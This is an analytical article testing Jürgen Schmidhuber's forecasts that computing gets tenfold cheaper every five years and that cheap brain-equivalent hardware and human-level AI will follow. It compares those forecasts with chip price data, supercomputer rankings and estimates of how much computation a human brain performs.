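# Jürgen Schmidhuber's forecasts of computing costs and human-level AI

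## The three forecasts and the argument that joins them

Jürgen Schmidhuber, born in Munich in 1963, is a German computer scientist who works on artificial neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. His best-known work is long short-term memory (LSTM), a type of network for sequences such as speech and text. He and his student Sepp Hochreiter developed it in the 1990s. He is a scientific director of IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, and heads the AI initiative at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia. In September 2026 he also became chief scientific advisor to a Tokyo company, according to Sakana AI's *The Next Frontier* (2026). His main goal since the age of 15 has been to build a self-improving AI smarter than himself and then retire, according to the biography in ICLR's conference programme,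 *Invited Talk # 1* (2026).

Since the early 2000s he has also forecast when the hardware for such a machine, and the machine itself, might arrive. His forecasts come down to three:

- Computing gets about ten times cheaper every five years (the five-year rule, for short).
- Cheap devices will match the human brain in raw computing power.
- Human-level AI, able to do most or all of what a person can do in the physical world as well as on a screen, will follow soon after.

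Schmidhuber makes all three forecasts in *Falling Walls*, a 2017 essay in Scientific American. He expects "rather cheap" networks the size of the human cortex in 25 years, and an AI as smart as a little animal "within not so many years". He says human-level AI may come soon after monkey-level AI.

A price trend alone implies nothing about intelligence. To get from one to the other, the argument needs three premises:

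1. The price of compute, meaning the amount of calculation a machine can do, falls at a steady exponential rate: it shrinks by the same factor in every period of the same length.
2. A human brain has a fixed, finite amount of raw computing power.
3. Software keeps pace with hardware.

If all three premises hold, human-level AI follows within decades. The falling price of computing and the brain's finite capacity together give a date at which a given sum of money buys as many operations per second as one brain performs. Few people would deny that the brain's capacity is finite, since the brain is a physical object, but estimates of that capacity differ widely. A computer that reaches this speed would not necessarily be intelligent, since it could be running only payroll software. The forecast of human-level AI therefore also depends on the premise about software.

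### Trivial and nontrivial predictions

Schmidhuber did not regard most of this as daring. In *2006*, his survey of what he counts as the first 75 years of AI, he calls predictions that naively extrapolate current trends "trivial" (Schmidhuber, 2007). He starts with hardware, predicting that computers would keep getting about a thousand times faster per decade (he later said a hundred), making them at least a million times faster by 2031. By frequent estimates, supercomputers of the time had roughly 1 percent of a brain's raw power, so a millionfold increase would give each supercomputer of 2031 10,000 "brain powers". He expected even cheap devices to have many.

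Schmidhuber calls a prediction nontrivial if it anticipates a revolutionary breakthrough that most people will not believe in until it happens. He cites the World Wide Web, which very few scientists or science-fiction authors foresaw in 1985. Such predictions are hard to make by definition, and he mostly declined to make any. He did look for a pattern in the timing of past breakthroughs, and he used it to derive the Omega point, a date around 2040 when the intervals between breakthroughs would shrink to zero.

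Schmidhuber calls his software forecast trivial too. He predicts fairly general problem-solvers that will outdo most if not all humans in many domains of commercial interest, and he says this only looks bold, since so many experts would agree with it. The hardware forecast continued a curve that anyone could plot, but the software forecast relied on expert opinion. Such opinion had a poor record on this subject, and he recalls in the same paper that failed prophecies of human-level AI discredited some of the field's research in the 1960s and 1970s. He attributes the failures to hardware, because those prophets had only a tiny fraction of the brain's computing power to work with. His view that hardware was the missing ingredient partly explains why he worried so little about the rest.

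The 2007 software forecast was also narrower than human-level AI, because a system can beat most people in many commercial domains and still be unable to cook a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen. The 2017 essay drops the restriction to commercial domains.

### Why he expected software to keep pace

Schmidhuber predicted that theory and software would keep up with hardware. "We are convinced they will," he wrote in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* in 2006, and he repeated those words in 2007. His reasons came from mathematics and from working programs.

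The mathematics concerned universal problem solvers, which are methods that provably do as well as possible, in some precise sense, across a huge class of problems. The most general is AIXI, by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI gives a weight to every computable account of how its surroundings might behave. It then finds the sequence of actions with the highest expected reward under the weighted mixture, takes the first action and starts again. No computer can run it, because the mixture has infinitely many members. Hutter also devised a computable method that solves any well-defined problem about as fast as the fastest program for it, plus a fixed amount of extra time that may be enormous. Schmidhuber's own contribution was the Gödel machine, a program that contains a formal description of itself and searches for proofs about its own future performance. It rewrites part of its code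 once it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected reward. As of 2006 nobody had built a practical one, as Schmidhuber acknowledged.

The working programs were recurrent neural networks, whose feedback connections give them a memory and, in principle, let them compute anything an ordinary computer can. Early versions could not learn to use information from far back in a sequence, because the error signals that guide learning faded or exploded as they passed back through it. LSTM overcame this problem. In one experiment, researchers trained an LSTM on the 30 shortest examples of a simple artificial language, in which each string is a run of one letter followed by equally long runs of a second and a third. No run in these examples was longer than 10 letters, yet the network could correctly continue strings with runs of 1,000 or more. LSTM also roughly matched the statistical method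 that then dominated speech recognition when tested on recordings of spoken digits. Schmidhuber expected the mathematical and practical strands to converge.

These are reasonable grounds for thinking that general learning programs are possible, but much weaker grounds for a claim about the pace of progress. A proof that an ideal learner exists does not indicate when anyone will build a usable one, and faster chips do not help with a procedure that no computer can carry out. The LSTM results were real progress on small tasks, but Schmidhuber gave no measure of how quickly such progress was coming, so there was no way to check whether it matched a thousandfold gain per decade. His own history of the period suggests it did not. He credits much of the practical progress of the 1990s and 2000s to better hardware and finds few if any obvious fundamental advances in algorithms. He notes that the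 IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov was a fast computer with a fairly standard algorithm.

A defender could use that history to support the argument. If ordinary algorithms on faster machines produced most of the progress, then software only has to be good enough to use the hardware, and doesn't have to improve as fast. Schmidhuber says something close to this when he predicts that many hard tasks will become easy without fundamental changes to the algorithms. Cheaper compute also speeds up the search for better algorithms because, as *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) points out, it lets researchers run more experiments in the same time. The premises are then less independent than they look, since software would probably improve more slowly if computing prices stopped falling.

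His reasons have changed over the years. By 2017 he held that LSTM alone would not be enough, because it needs a teacher to supply the right answers. He now relied on "artificial curiosity", his term for systems that set their own goals and invent experiments to find out how the world works. He told Der Spiegel (2026) that only the speed of light and the available computing power limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds a better version of itself, which builds a better one, and so on. In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, Schmidhuber (2026) adds that the full form will also need hardware that improves itself. He does not list a shortage of good algorithms as an obstacle in either source.

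There is now better evidence for the software premise than Schmidhuber had in 2007. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post on large language models, collects three estimates of how fast algorithms improve. They imply that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months, a roughly three- to fourfold gain each year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, find that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year over the past five years, six times faster than the price of compute. By these measures, software has more than kept up with hardware. But the figures track how fast the compute or money needed to match an existing score falls, so they are only indirect evidence of how soon AI will gain abilities it lacks.

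### Units and rates

Computing speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, where each operation adds or multiplies two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Price-performance is the speed that a dollar or euro of hardware buys. Some sources give the inverse, a cost per GFLOPS. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI's future, defines this as the cost of hardware that could theoretically perform a billion such operations per second.

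Two figures in FLOP/s are comparable only at the same numerical precision. A chip that stores each number with fewer digits can process more numbers per second, and many AI programs tolerate the lower precision. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites a gain of up to tenfold in price-performance from hardware support for lower-precision formats. Under the five-year rule, a tenfold gain equals five years of progress, so the choice of precision can determine whether a forecast looks early or late.

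Rates of improvement stated over different periods are easier to compare as annual rates. If price-performance grows by a factor F in T years, it grows by F^(1/T) each year. A tenfold gain in five years is 10^(1/5), or about 1.58 times a year, which means a doubling every 1.5 years. General-purpose processors doubled in performance at that pace from 1985 to 2003, according to *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (2019). A thousandfold gain in a decade is 1000^(1/10), almost exactly a doubling every year. Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind puts the growth in hardware price-performance at about 1.5 times a year, as the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 reported in *AI成本或暴降百万倍* (2026). At that rate, a tenfold gain takes about 5.7 years.

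| Stated rate | Factor per year | Doubling time | Time to tenfold | Factor in 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times per decade (Schmidhuber, 2006 and 2007) | 2.0 | 1.0 year | 3.3 years | about 32 million |
| 10 times per five years (Schmidhuber, 2017) | 1.58 | 1.5 years | 5 years | 100,000 |
| 1.5 times a year (Genewein, 2026) | 1.5 | 1.7 years | 5.7 years | about 25,000 |

The last column shows why the rate matters. Schmidhuber's forecast of "at least a million" by 2031 was cautious under his 2007 rule, which gives 32 million over 25 years. Under his later rule, that figure is ten times too high, and the supercomputers of 2031 would have 1,000 brain powers instead of 10,000.

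The same arithmetic gives a date for brain-equivalent hardware. Suppose a brain performs B operations per second, a fixed budget buys C operations per second today, and price-performance grows tenfold every T years. The budget then buys one brain's worth after T × log₁₀(B/C) years. The 2017 essay contains a calculation of this form, with connections in place of operations. The largest LSTMs at the time had about a billion connections, and the cortex has more than 100,000 billion. The gap is a factor of about 100,000, or five tenfold steps, which take 25 years at five years each. Because the formula is logarithmic, a brain estimate that is too low by a factor of ten delays the date by only five years, so the argument can hold even if the estimate is quite inaccurate. The date is more sensitive to errors in the growth rate, because they change the length of every step. At 1.5 times a year,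 the same gap takes 28 years to close, and if a tenfold gain took ten years, it would take 50.

None of these rates includes better algorithms. 凤凰网 gives Genewein's figure for algorithmic gains as about threefold a year. Multiplied by the hardware gain, that makes 4.5 times a year in effective compute, which counts both kinds of improvement. Effective compute per dollar would then grow tenfold in about a year and a half. Schmidhuber's five-year rule covers only hardware, so this faster rate doesn't show that the rule is too conservative.

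### What makes a forecast testable

A forecast can be scored only if it gives a measurable quantity, a threshold and a date. Schmidhuber sometimes supplies all three. In *Interview with Jürgen Schmidhuber* he says that an AI data centre worth $500 billion today will be worth $50 billion in five years and $5 billion in ten. This can be checked once "worth" is defined as either the resale price or the cost of building the same capacity new. He also says that smaller, cheaper computers will "soon" do what the large data centres do today, but he gives no year or price, so almost any outcome could count as a success.

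The forecasts about brain-equivalent devices fall somewhere in between. The 2007 version gives a date, 2031, but doesn't specify what a "cheap" device costs or how many brain powers count as "many". The 2017 version gives a date, 2042, and a number of connections, but no price. The version reported in 2022 has no date either. *Computational evolution leads to smarter AI* (Malinga, 2022) quotes Schmidhuber telling a summit in Riyadh that little devices with the computing power of a brain would arrive "very soon". An assessor can make such statements testable by choosing a price, say $1,000, and an estimate of the brain's computing power, but the verdict will then depend partly on those choices.

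His forecast of human-level AI is the least precise. He says only that we "may" have it "soon after" monkey-level AI. He does not say how long that interval would be, and he gives no test for whether an AI has reached monkey level.

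## Is computing ten times cheaper every five years?

Schmidhuber started with a faster rate, writing in his 2007 survey that hardware in the 1990s and 2000s was "getting roughly 1000 times faster per Euro per decade". He added that personal computers had become 1,000 times more powerful in about ten years, which let them run speech recognition and translation methods that had been too costly. By April 2017, in Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber*, he had switched to a tenfold gain every five years. He repeated the slower rate that year in his essay for Scientific American, where he called the trend older than Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In 2022 he told the Riyadh summit that computing had improved by "a factor-of-100-per-decade" since 1941, as Malinga reported. In July 2026 he said on the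 Big Technology Podcast that the five-year rule was "still true", according to the transcript in StationLM's *AI Pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2026).

None of these statements explains the change, but their wording suggests a reason. The 2007 figure describes two recent decades, while the later one is an average since 1941. From 2006 to 2026, computing would become a million times cheaper at the older rate and ten thousand times cheaper at the newer one.

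### The calculation from Zuse's machine

The German engineer Konrad Zuse finished the first working program-controlled computer in 1941, and it performed about one operation per second. In 2017 Schmidhuber estimated that computing had become about a million billion times cheaper in the 75 years since. That is a factor of 10^15, or fifteen tenfold drops in price, which averages one every five years.

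An average between two endpoints doesn't show how the rate varied between them. If the 2007 rate was right for the 1990s and 2000s, those two decades account for six of the fifteen tenfold steps, and the other 55 years account for nine, at about six years each. Both of Schmidhuber's rates could therefore be right for their own periods. But forecasting the next 25 years requires the current rate, which an average since 1941 doesn't provide.

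The endpoints are also vague, because Schmidhuber does not give the price of Zuse's machine, say whether he adjusts for inflation, or specify what kind of operation he is counting.

He has made several other comparisons of this sort, which can be set against the rule:

| Period | Schmidhuber's factor | Factor under the five-year rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 to 1971 | 1 million | 1 million |
| 1941 to 2022 | almost 10^18 | about 1.6 × 10^16 |
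| 1941 to 2026 | almost 10^18 | 10^17 |
| 1987 to 2026 | about 100 million | about 63 million |
| 1991 to 2026 | 10 million | 10 million |
| 1994 to 2026 | 100,000 | about 2.5 million |

Some of these match the rule so closely that he probably calculated them from it, in which case they aren't evidence for it. Others don't fit. In 2022 and again in 2026, he used nearly the same figure for progress since 1941, although under the rule computing should have become about six times cheaper in between.

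The figure of 100,000 for 1994 is too low by a factor of 25. It comes from Schmidhuber's technical note of September 2026, which also gives the figure for 1987. Together, the two figures imply that computing became a thousand times cheaper in seven years, which is faster than even his 2007 rate. He probably used an old number without updating it. The note draws on an earlier text, and 100,000 would have been right in 2019, since the rule gives that factor for 25 years.

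### What the price records show

Independent price data show less regular progress. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, quotes AI Impacts' finding that the computing speed a dollar bought grew tenfold about every four years over roughly the quarter-century to 2017, slightly faster than the five-year rule. AI Impacts also found that between 2011 and 2017 the cheapest hardware improved more slowly, at a rate of tenfold every 10 to 16 years. If the figure were 12 years, a dollar would buy about seven times as much computing speed after a decade, compared with a hundred times under the five-year rule.

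That is far from what the rule predicts, and the period covers much of the decade Schmidhuber used as an example in Riyadh, where he said that a computer cost 100 times more in 2012 than in 2022. The AI Impacts figures are for single-precision (32-bit) arithmetic, and they leave out the later gains from chips built for AI and its less precise arithmetic.

AI chips have done better. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI trends, compares two chips by Nvidia, the leading maker of AI hardware. Adjusted for inflation, the GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at launch in 2016. It delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. That is a gain of 49 percent a year, or tenfold every 5.7 years. The five-year rule would have given a 63-fold gain, and the 2007 rate about 500-fold.

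Epoch AI's main estimate measures the average performance buyers got per dollar. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold, covering 24 kinds of chip, by the amount spent on them in constant 2025 dollars. An exponential trend fitted to the 12 quarters rises by 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still gave the same central figure in November 2026.

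A tenfold gain every five years requires growth of 58 percent a year, which lies inside the interval. Growth of 49 percent a year gives a 7.3-fold gain over five years, and the ends of the interval give 4.7-fold and 12.6-fold gains. The five-year rule therefore looks somewhat optimistic for recent years, but the data do not contradict it.

Three years is a short period, and the growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose at only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The estimate also depends on the method. Schmidhuber's calculation, which starts in 1941, uses only the first and last data points. Doing the same with the first and last quarters here gives about 40 percent a year.

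Combining these rates gives a rough estimate for the whole period since 2006. A tenfold gain every four years until 2011, every 12 years until 2016, and 49 percent a year after that would multiply performance per dollar by about 2,500 by 2026. The estimate mixes different kinds of chips and measures, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of a few. It is a quarter of the gain predicted by the five-year rule, which puts progress three years behind that rule. The 2007 rate overstates the gain by a factor of 400, which is too much for any reasonable choice of measure to explain.

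### How the choice of measure changes the answer

Epoch AI multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip that handles four times as many 4-bit numbers as 16-bit numbers per second therefore gets the same score for both. Counting operations alone would give a fourfold gain, equal to three years of progress under the five-year rule.

The choice of number format also affects the comparison with Zuse. Under the rule, the price of his machine should buy 10^17 operations per second in 2026. At the average chip price of late 2025, that speed costs about $1.1 million with 16-bit numbers and under $300,000 with 4-bit numbers. Real programs rarely reach a chip's peak speed in either format.

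Prices are also uncertain, since most AI chips have no single list price. Epoch AI uses reported deals, company statements and order values to estimate what buyers paid. It puts Nvidia's H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, but keeps the prices of most other chips fixed, so it misses later discounts on them. For chips that Google and Amazon design for their own use, it uses what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, which makes those chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer.

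Performance per dollar can improve at a different rate for the best chip available than for the average chip sold. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered about 2.6 times as much performance per dollar as the average, a lead equal to about two years of progress under the rule. But it had been on the market since 2024, and no chip in the data offered better value by the end of 2025. Over that period, the average improved quickly while the best value available hardly changed, so part of the recent growth came from buyers replacing poor-value chips with better ones.

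### The shortage of 2026 and the limits of chips

Epoch AI's price series stops at the end of 2025, just before renting AI chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), became more expensive. Amazon's cloud business raised the rental price of one Nvidia GPU by 15 percent in January 2026, according to Introl's *AWS Raises GPU Prices 15%*. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that rental prices for Nvidia's H100 had risen 40 percent by spring. It attributes the rise to a surge in demand for AI models, which also drove up the price of memory chips.

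Memory makes up 63 percent of the component costs of AI chips, up from 52 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Akash Network cites a forecast that server memory prices will keep rising through the second half of 2027, and news reports that Nvidia systems shipping in early 2027 will cost 15 to 17 percent more. Akash sells rented computing, so it benefits if customers fear higher purchase prices.

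These increases are painful for buyers but small compared with an exponential trend. If performance per dollar otherwise grows 49 percent a year, a 16 percent price rise cancels about four and a half months of progress, and a 40 percent rise cancels about ten months. The shortage would refute the rule only if prices kept rising like this for years. Rental prices also depend on how many customers compete for the same machines, so they can fall again once supply catches up.

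A more lasting threat is that chips stop improving. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, holds that Moore's Law has ended and so computing must move to specialised chips, according to No Priors' *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Reasoning Models* (2026). His argument is credible even though his company sells those chips. Specialised chips gain speed by giving up flexibility and precision, and designers can do that only so many times. For example, a number format that has already shrunk from 16 bits to 4 can't shrink much further.

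AI chips kept improving at about 49 percent a year through 2025, well after ordinary processors had slowed, which is evidence that the trend is not about to end. Schmidhuber can also cite computing's earlier moves from relays to vacuum tubes to transistors. In his 2007 survey, he noted that a new kind of switch does the same job as the old one, only faster.

In the 2017 essay, he also argues from physics that Bremermann's limit, a theoretical maximum for the computing speed of a kilogram of matter, is more than 10^20 times higher than 10^30 operations per second, and he does not expect the trend to come near it before the next century. This is weak support for the rule, because the slowdown of the 2010s happened far below any such limit. In practice, progress depends on whether manufacturers know how to make a better chip and can sell it at a profit.

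### The $500 billion data centre

Schmidhuber also applies the rule to investments in AI. In *Interview with Jürgen Schmidhuber*, he forecast that a $500 billion data centre will be worth $50 billion in five years. In the July 2026 podcast, he said that $1,000 billion invested in GPUs would lose $900 billion within five years. The cost of rebuilding the same capacity and the resale value of the old machines may fall at different rates, so they have to be tested separately.

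Computers are only part of the cost of rebuilding a data centre. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a data centre typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion of this, and the building, land, labour, and mechanical and electrical equipment account for the other $14 billion.

With the same split, a $500 billion data centre would include about $341 billion of computing hardware and $159 billion of everything else. If all the hardware followed the five-year rule, replacing it after five years would cost $34 billion. With the other costs unchanged, the total would be $193 billion, nearly four times Schmidhuber's $50 billion. If hardware costs instead fell at the rate Epoch AI measured for chips, the total would be about $205 billion. Both totals are probably too high for a new site, because more efficient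 chips would need a smaller building and less power equipment to do the same work. But the total would fall to $50 billion only if those other costs also fell by nine-tenths.

Resale value depends on how much an old machine can still earn. Under the rule, rent for an existing chip should fall by about 60 percent in two years, because newer chips do the same work for that much less. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks advertised prices at 75 providers. The median price for chips released from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. Under the rule, it would have fallen to about $0.52. The median for chips released before 2020 fell by 40 percent, from $1.77 to $1.06. These figures are approximate because the mix of listings changes from month to month, but they show that old hardware is holding its value far better than Schmidhuber expects. The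 shortage is probably a large part of the reason, and the effect may fade as the shortage eases.

IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, is even more pessimistic than Schmidhuber about old chips. In Business Chief's *IBM CEO*, Krishna says that owners must get full use out of them in five years, then throw them away and refill the data centre, which would mean the hardware loses all its value in that time.

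A fall in value becomes a loss only if the machines have not earned enough in the meantime. Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt data centre spreads the cost of servers over their working life and adds a return for investors, which comes to 24 cents a year for each dollar spent. At that rate, $1,000 billion of servers must bring in about $240 billion a year after paying for electricity and other running costs. In the same model, the whole data centre costs about $13 billion a year if its computing hardware lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. Schmidhuber argues that nobody has a business model that can recover the investment. His forecast of a $900 billion loss therefore depends on future AI revenue at least as much as on the price of chips.

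### The price of AI performance

The price of getting a task done with AI has fallen much faster than the price of compute. Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests covering mathematics, science and games, and estimated that the price fell by a factor of 13 each year. OpenAI's o3 model answered 75 percent of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for four hundredths of a cent a question, about 725 times less.

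Prices fell by a factor of 7 to 10 a year for game-based puzzles and 16 to 19 a year for mathematics. They fell fastest just after AI first reached a given score, by a factor of 75 a year, and the decline slowed to a factor of 4.7 a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up.

Their statement that AI is getting cheaper "six times faster than compute" makes sense as a comparison of exponential rates, not of yearly factors. If it meant that AI's yearly factor of 13 was six times the factor for compute, then their comparison with lithium batteries, "18 times faster", would give batteries a yearly factor below one, meaning that batteries had become more expensive. With exponential rates, compute gets cheaper each year by a factor of the sixth root of 13, or about 1.53. That is a tenfold fall every 5.4 years, close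 to Schmidhuber's rule.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also finds a rapid fall, though a slower one. It estimates that better hardware, better algorithms and competition together cut the price of a given test score by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Neither estimate measures technical progress alone. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, objected that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so customers may be paying less than the service costs to provide.

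Even the lower estimate is much faster than the five-year rule, which supports Schmidhuber's other prediction that small, cheap computers will soon do the work of today's large data centres. Slower machines could do that work if newer software needs far less computation. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that openly available models that can run on a single consumer graphics card trail the best models by a year or less.

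## When do cheap devices match a human brain?

A falling price of compute gives a date for brain-equivalent hardware only once someone has decided how much computing a brain does. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, left that decision to others. He expected the fastest computers to match brains in raw power by 2015, "according to frequent estimates based on Moore's law". His later forecasts cover cheaper machines and larger numbers of brains:

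| Forecast made in | Hardware | Expected power | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 and 2006 | The fastest computers | One brain | 2015 |
| 2006 | Individual machines | Approaching all human brains combined | 2030 to 2040 |
| 2007 | "Many computers" | Substantially more than one brain | Around 2020 |
| 2007 | Supercomputers | 10,000 brains | 2031 |
| 2007 | Cheap devices | "Many" brains | 2031 |
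| 2017 | "Rather cheap" networks | Over 100,000 billion connections, the size of one cortex | 2042 |
| 2022 | Little devices | One brain | "Very soon" |
| 2022 | The same kind of device | All human brains combined | 50 years after that |

The later forecasts, including the 25 years in the 2017 essay, follow from the five-year rule, under which each tenfold step takes five years. Going from matching one brain to matching ten billion takes ten such steps, or 50 years, the interval Malinga reported from the Riyadh talk.

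The 2006 forecast for all brains combined does not follow from the rate Schmidhuber was using then. If a machine matched one brain in 2015 and became a thousand times faster per decade, it would match about 32 million brains in 2040, less than 1 percent of humanity. It would match ten billion brains in 2048.

Between 2007 and 2017, Schmidhuber pushed back his date for cheap brain-level hardware by more than a decade. The slower rate explains part of the delay. He had also switched from counting operations per second to counting connections.

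### How much computing does a brain do?

Schmidhuber gives no figure for a brain's speed in the 2007 survey, but his estimate that the supercomputers of the day had reached roughly 1 percent of it implies one. The fastest, IBM's BlueGene/L, ran at 280.6 trillion operations per second according to TOP500 (2006), a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest computers. A hundred times that is 2.8 × 10^16 operations per second.

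In his 2017 Scientific American essay, Schmidhuber allows for far more computing power per brain. He writes that ten billion brains together probably cannot execute more than 10^30 meaningful operations per second, or at most 10^20 each. This is a ceiling and the other figure is an estimate, so they don't contradict each other. But the ceiling is about 3,600 times higher, a gap that takes nearly 18 years to close under the five-year rule. Whether a forecast succeeds can therefore depend on which figure is used.

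The most thorough independent study is Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after conversations with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software, and compared four methods:

- Model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do, and count the operations.
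- Take a part of the brain whose function computers can already approximate, such as the retina, and scale up.
- Use the brain's energy budget and the laws of physics to find an upper limit.
- Use the rate at which the brain moves information around as a clue to its capacity.

Carlsmith gave most weight to modelling the brain's mechanisms, and arrived at a plausible range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. In a simple version of the calculation, 10^14 synapses each pass on about one signal per second, and each signal takes ten operations, for a total of 10^15 FLOP/s. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and gave less than a 10 percent chance that a computer would need more than 10^21. He warned that the science was far from settled.

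*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) put the figure at 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second and predicted that a single computer would reach it in 20 to 30 years. It cited three approaches that agree: counting neurons and synapses, extrapolating from simulations of tiny parts of the brain, and comparing speech-recognition programs with the auditory cortex. But Hutter took the range from the futurist Ray Kurzweil rather than deriving it himself, so it is weaker support than it looks. Kurzweil's best-known calculation multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 operations per second to get 2 × 10^16. This is very close to the figure implied in Schmidhuber's survey, so Kurzweil was probably one source of its "frequent estimates".

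Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, argued in a 2015 blog post that such calculations leave out most of what neurons do. A neuron receives its inputs on branching fibres called dendrites. Experiments had recently shown that dendrites produce electrical spikes of their own, so they process signals before the cell body receives them. Dettmers concluded that one neuron resembles a small convolutional network, a type of program that slides a filter over its input to detect patterns. He estimated filter sizes for two kinds of cell in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that holds most of its neurons, and calculated that running them all would take about 10^21 operations per second. He regarded this as a lower bound because it ignores learning, gene regulation and the chemistry inside the cell.

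Dettmers's biology is sound, but his estimate depends heavily on his choice of model. He noted that a numerical method requiring less computation can reproduce the activity of real neurons, but he chose convolution because a network built that way can learn. His estimate therefore covers only one way to imitate a brain, and another may need less computation. He considered this objection arrogant, arguing that evolution has ruthlessly optimised an organ that uses so much energy. Yet evolution optimised the energy use of living cells, which is a different problem from reducing the number of operations on a chip.

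Dettmers's estimate of 10^21 operations per second also looks high on physical grounds as a measure of the brain's own computation. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If each operation erased one bit, Dettmers's figure would put the brain within a factor of seven of this limit, which would be remarkable for living tissue. Carlsmith's 10^15 is the better central estimate, though 10^17 would not be surprising.

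### Why connections and operations give different dates

A brain has far more connections than a chip but uses each one slowly, while a chip can use each of its connections thousands of times per second. Chips therefore match the brain's computing speed long before they match its number of connections.

A device that matches the brain needs memory for its connections. Schmidhuber counts more than 15 billion neurons in the cortex with 10,000 links each, or about 1.5 × 10^14 connections. Storing 10^14 connections takes 400 terabytes if each is a 32-bit number and 50 terabytes if each is a 4-bit number. Carlsmith reports that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who simulated a brain in more biological detail, lacked the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the synapses, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

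A computer must also move the stored numbers to the circuits that do the arithmetic, and the circuits sit idle if the numbers arrive too slowly. Carlsmith's estimates assume adequate memory and data transfer, so a machine that reaches 10^15 FLOP/s may still be unable to run a program the size of a brain.

Counting connections is also an uncertain way to compare devices with brains. Dettmers gives about 10 trillion synapses for the whole adult brain, a tenth of Schmidhuber's figure for the cortex alone. Using Dettmers's figure would move the 2042 forecast five years earlier. A synapse may store more or less information than one number in an artificial network.

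### Supercomputers in 2015 and 2031

The 2015 forecast came true by Schmidhuber's own estimate of the brain's computing power. According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2015), the Chinese machine Tianhe-2 led that November's ranking with 3.4 × 10^16 operations per second, a score it had first achieved in 2013. That is 1.2 times the figure for a brain implied in Schmidhuber's 2007 survey, above Hutter's range, and 34 times Carlsmith's central figure. By Dettmers's estimate, however, Tianhe-2 had about 0.003 percent of a brain's computing power.

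The forecast for around 2020 did less well. By the 2007 yardstick, only a handful of supercomputers had passed one brain by then, not the "many computers" Schmidhuber had forecast. Carlsmith put a single V100, an Nvidia data-centre chip that cost about $10,000, at 10^14 FLOP/s, or 0.4 percent of the brain in Schmidhuber's survey. On Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, ten such chips were enough, and many computers did match one.

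Schmidhuber expected supercomputers to have 10,000 brain powers, or 2.8 × 10^20 operations per second, in 2031. The current leader, LineShine in Shenzhen, performs 2.198 × 10^18 operations per second, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). That equals 78 brain powers. The top speed has grown about 7,800-fold since June 2006, close to the 10,000-fold growth that the five-year rule would give and far below the millionfold growth of the older rate. Part of the growth came from building bigger machines. LineShine draws 42 megawatts, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), compared with 18 for Tianhe-2.

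To meet the target, a successor to LineShine would have to be 128 times faster within five years. Since 2015 the top speed has grown tenfold about every six years. At that pace, it would reach the speed of roughly 500 brains by the end of 2031. Even all 500 machines on the list together perform 19.57 × 10^18 operations per second, or about 700 brains, according to 翁 (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*.

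But this ranking is no longer a good guide to the world's largest computers. It measures speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need but most AI programs don't. On a separate test that allows lower precision, the American machine El Capitan reaches 16.7 × 10^18 operations per second, nine times its score on the main test and equal to about 600 brains. Most new hardware goes into AI data centres that aren't in the ranking. 翁 cites an estimate by Epoch AI that the world's installed AI chips have the computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s.

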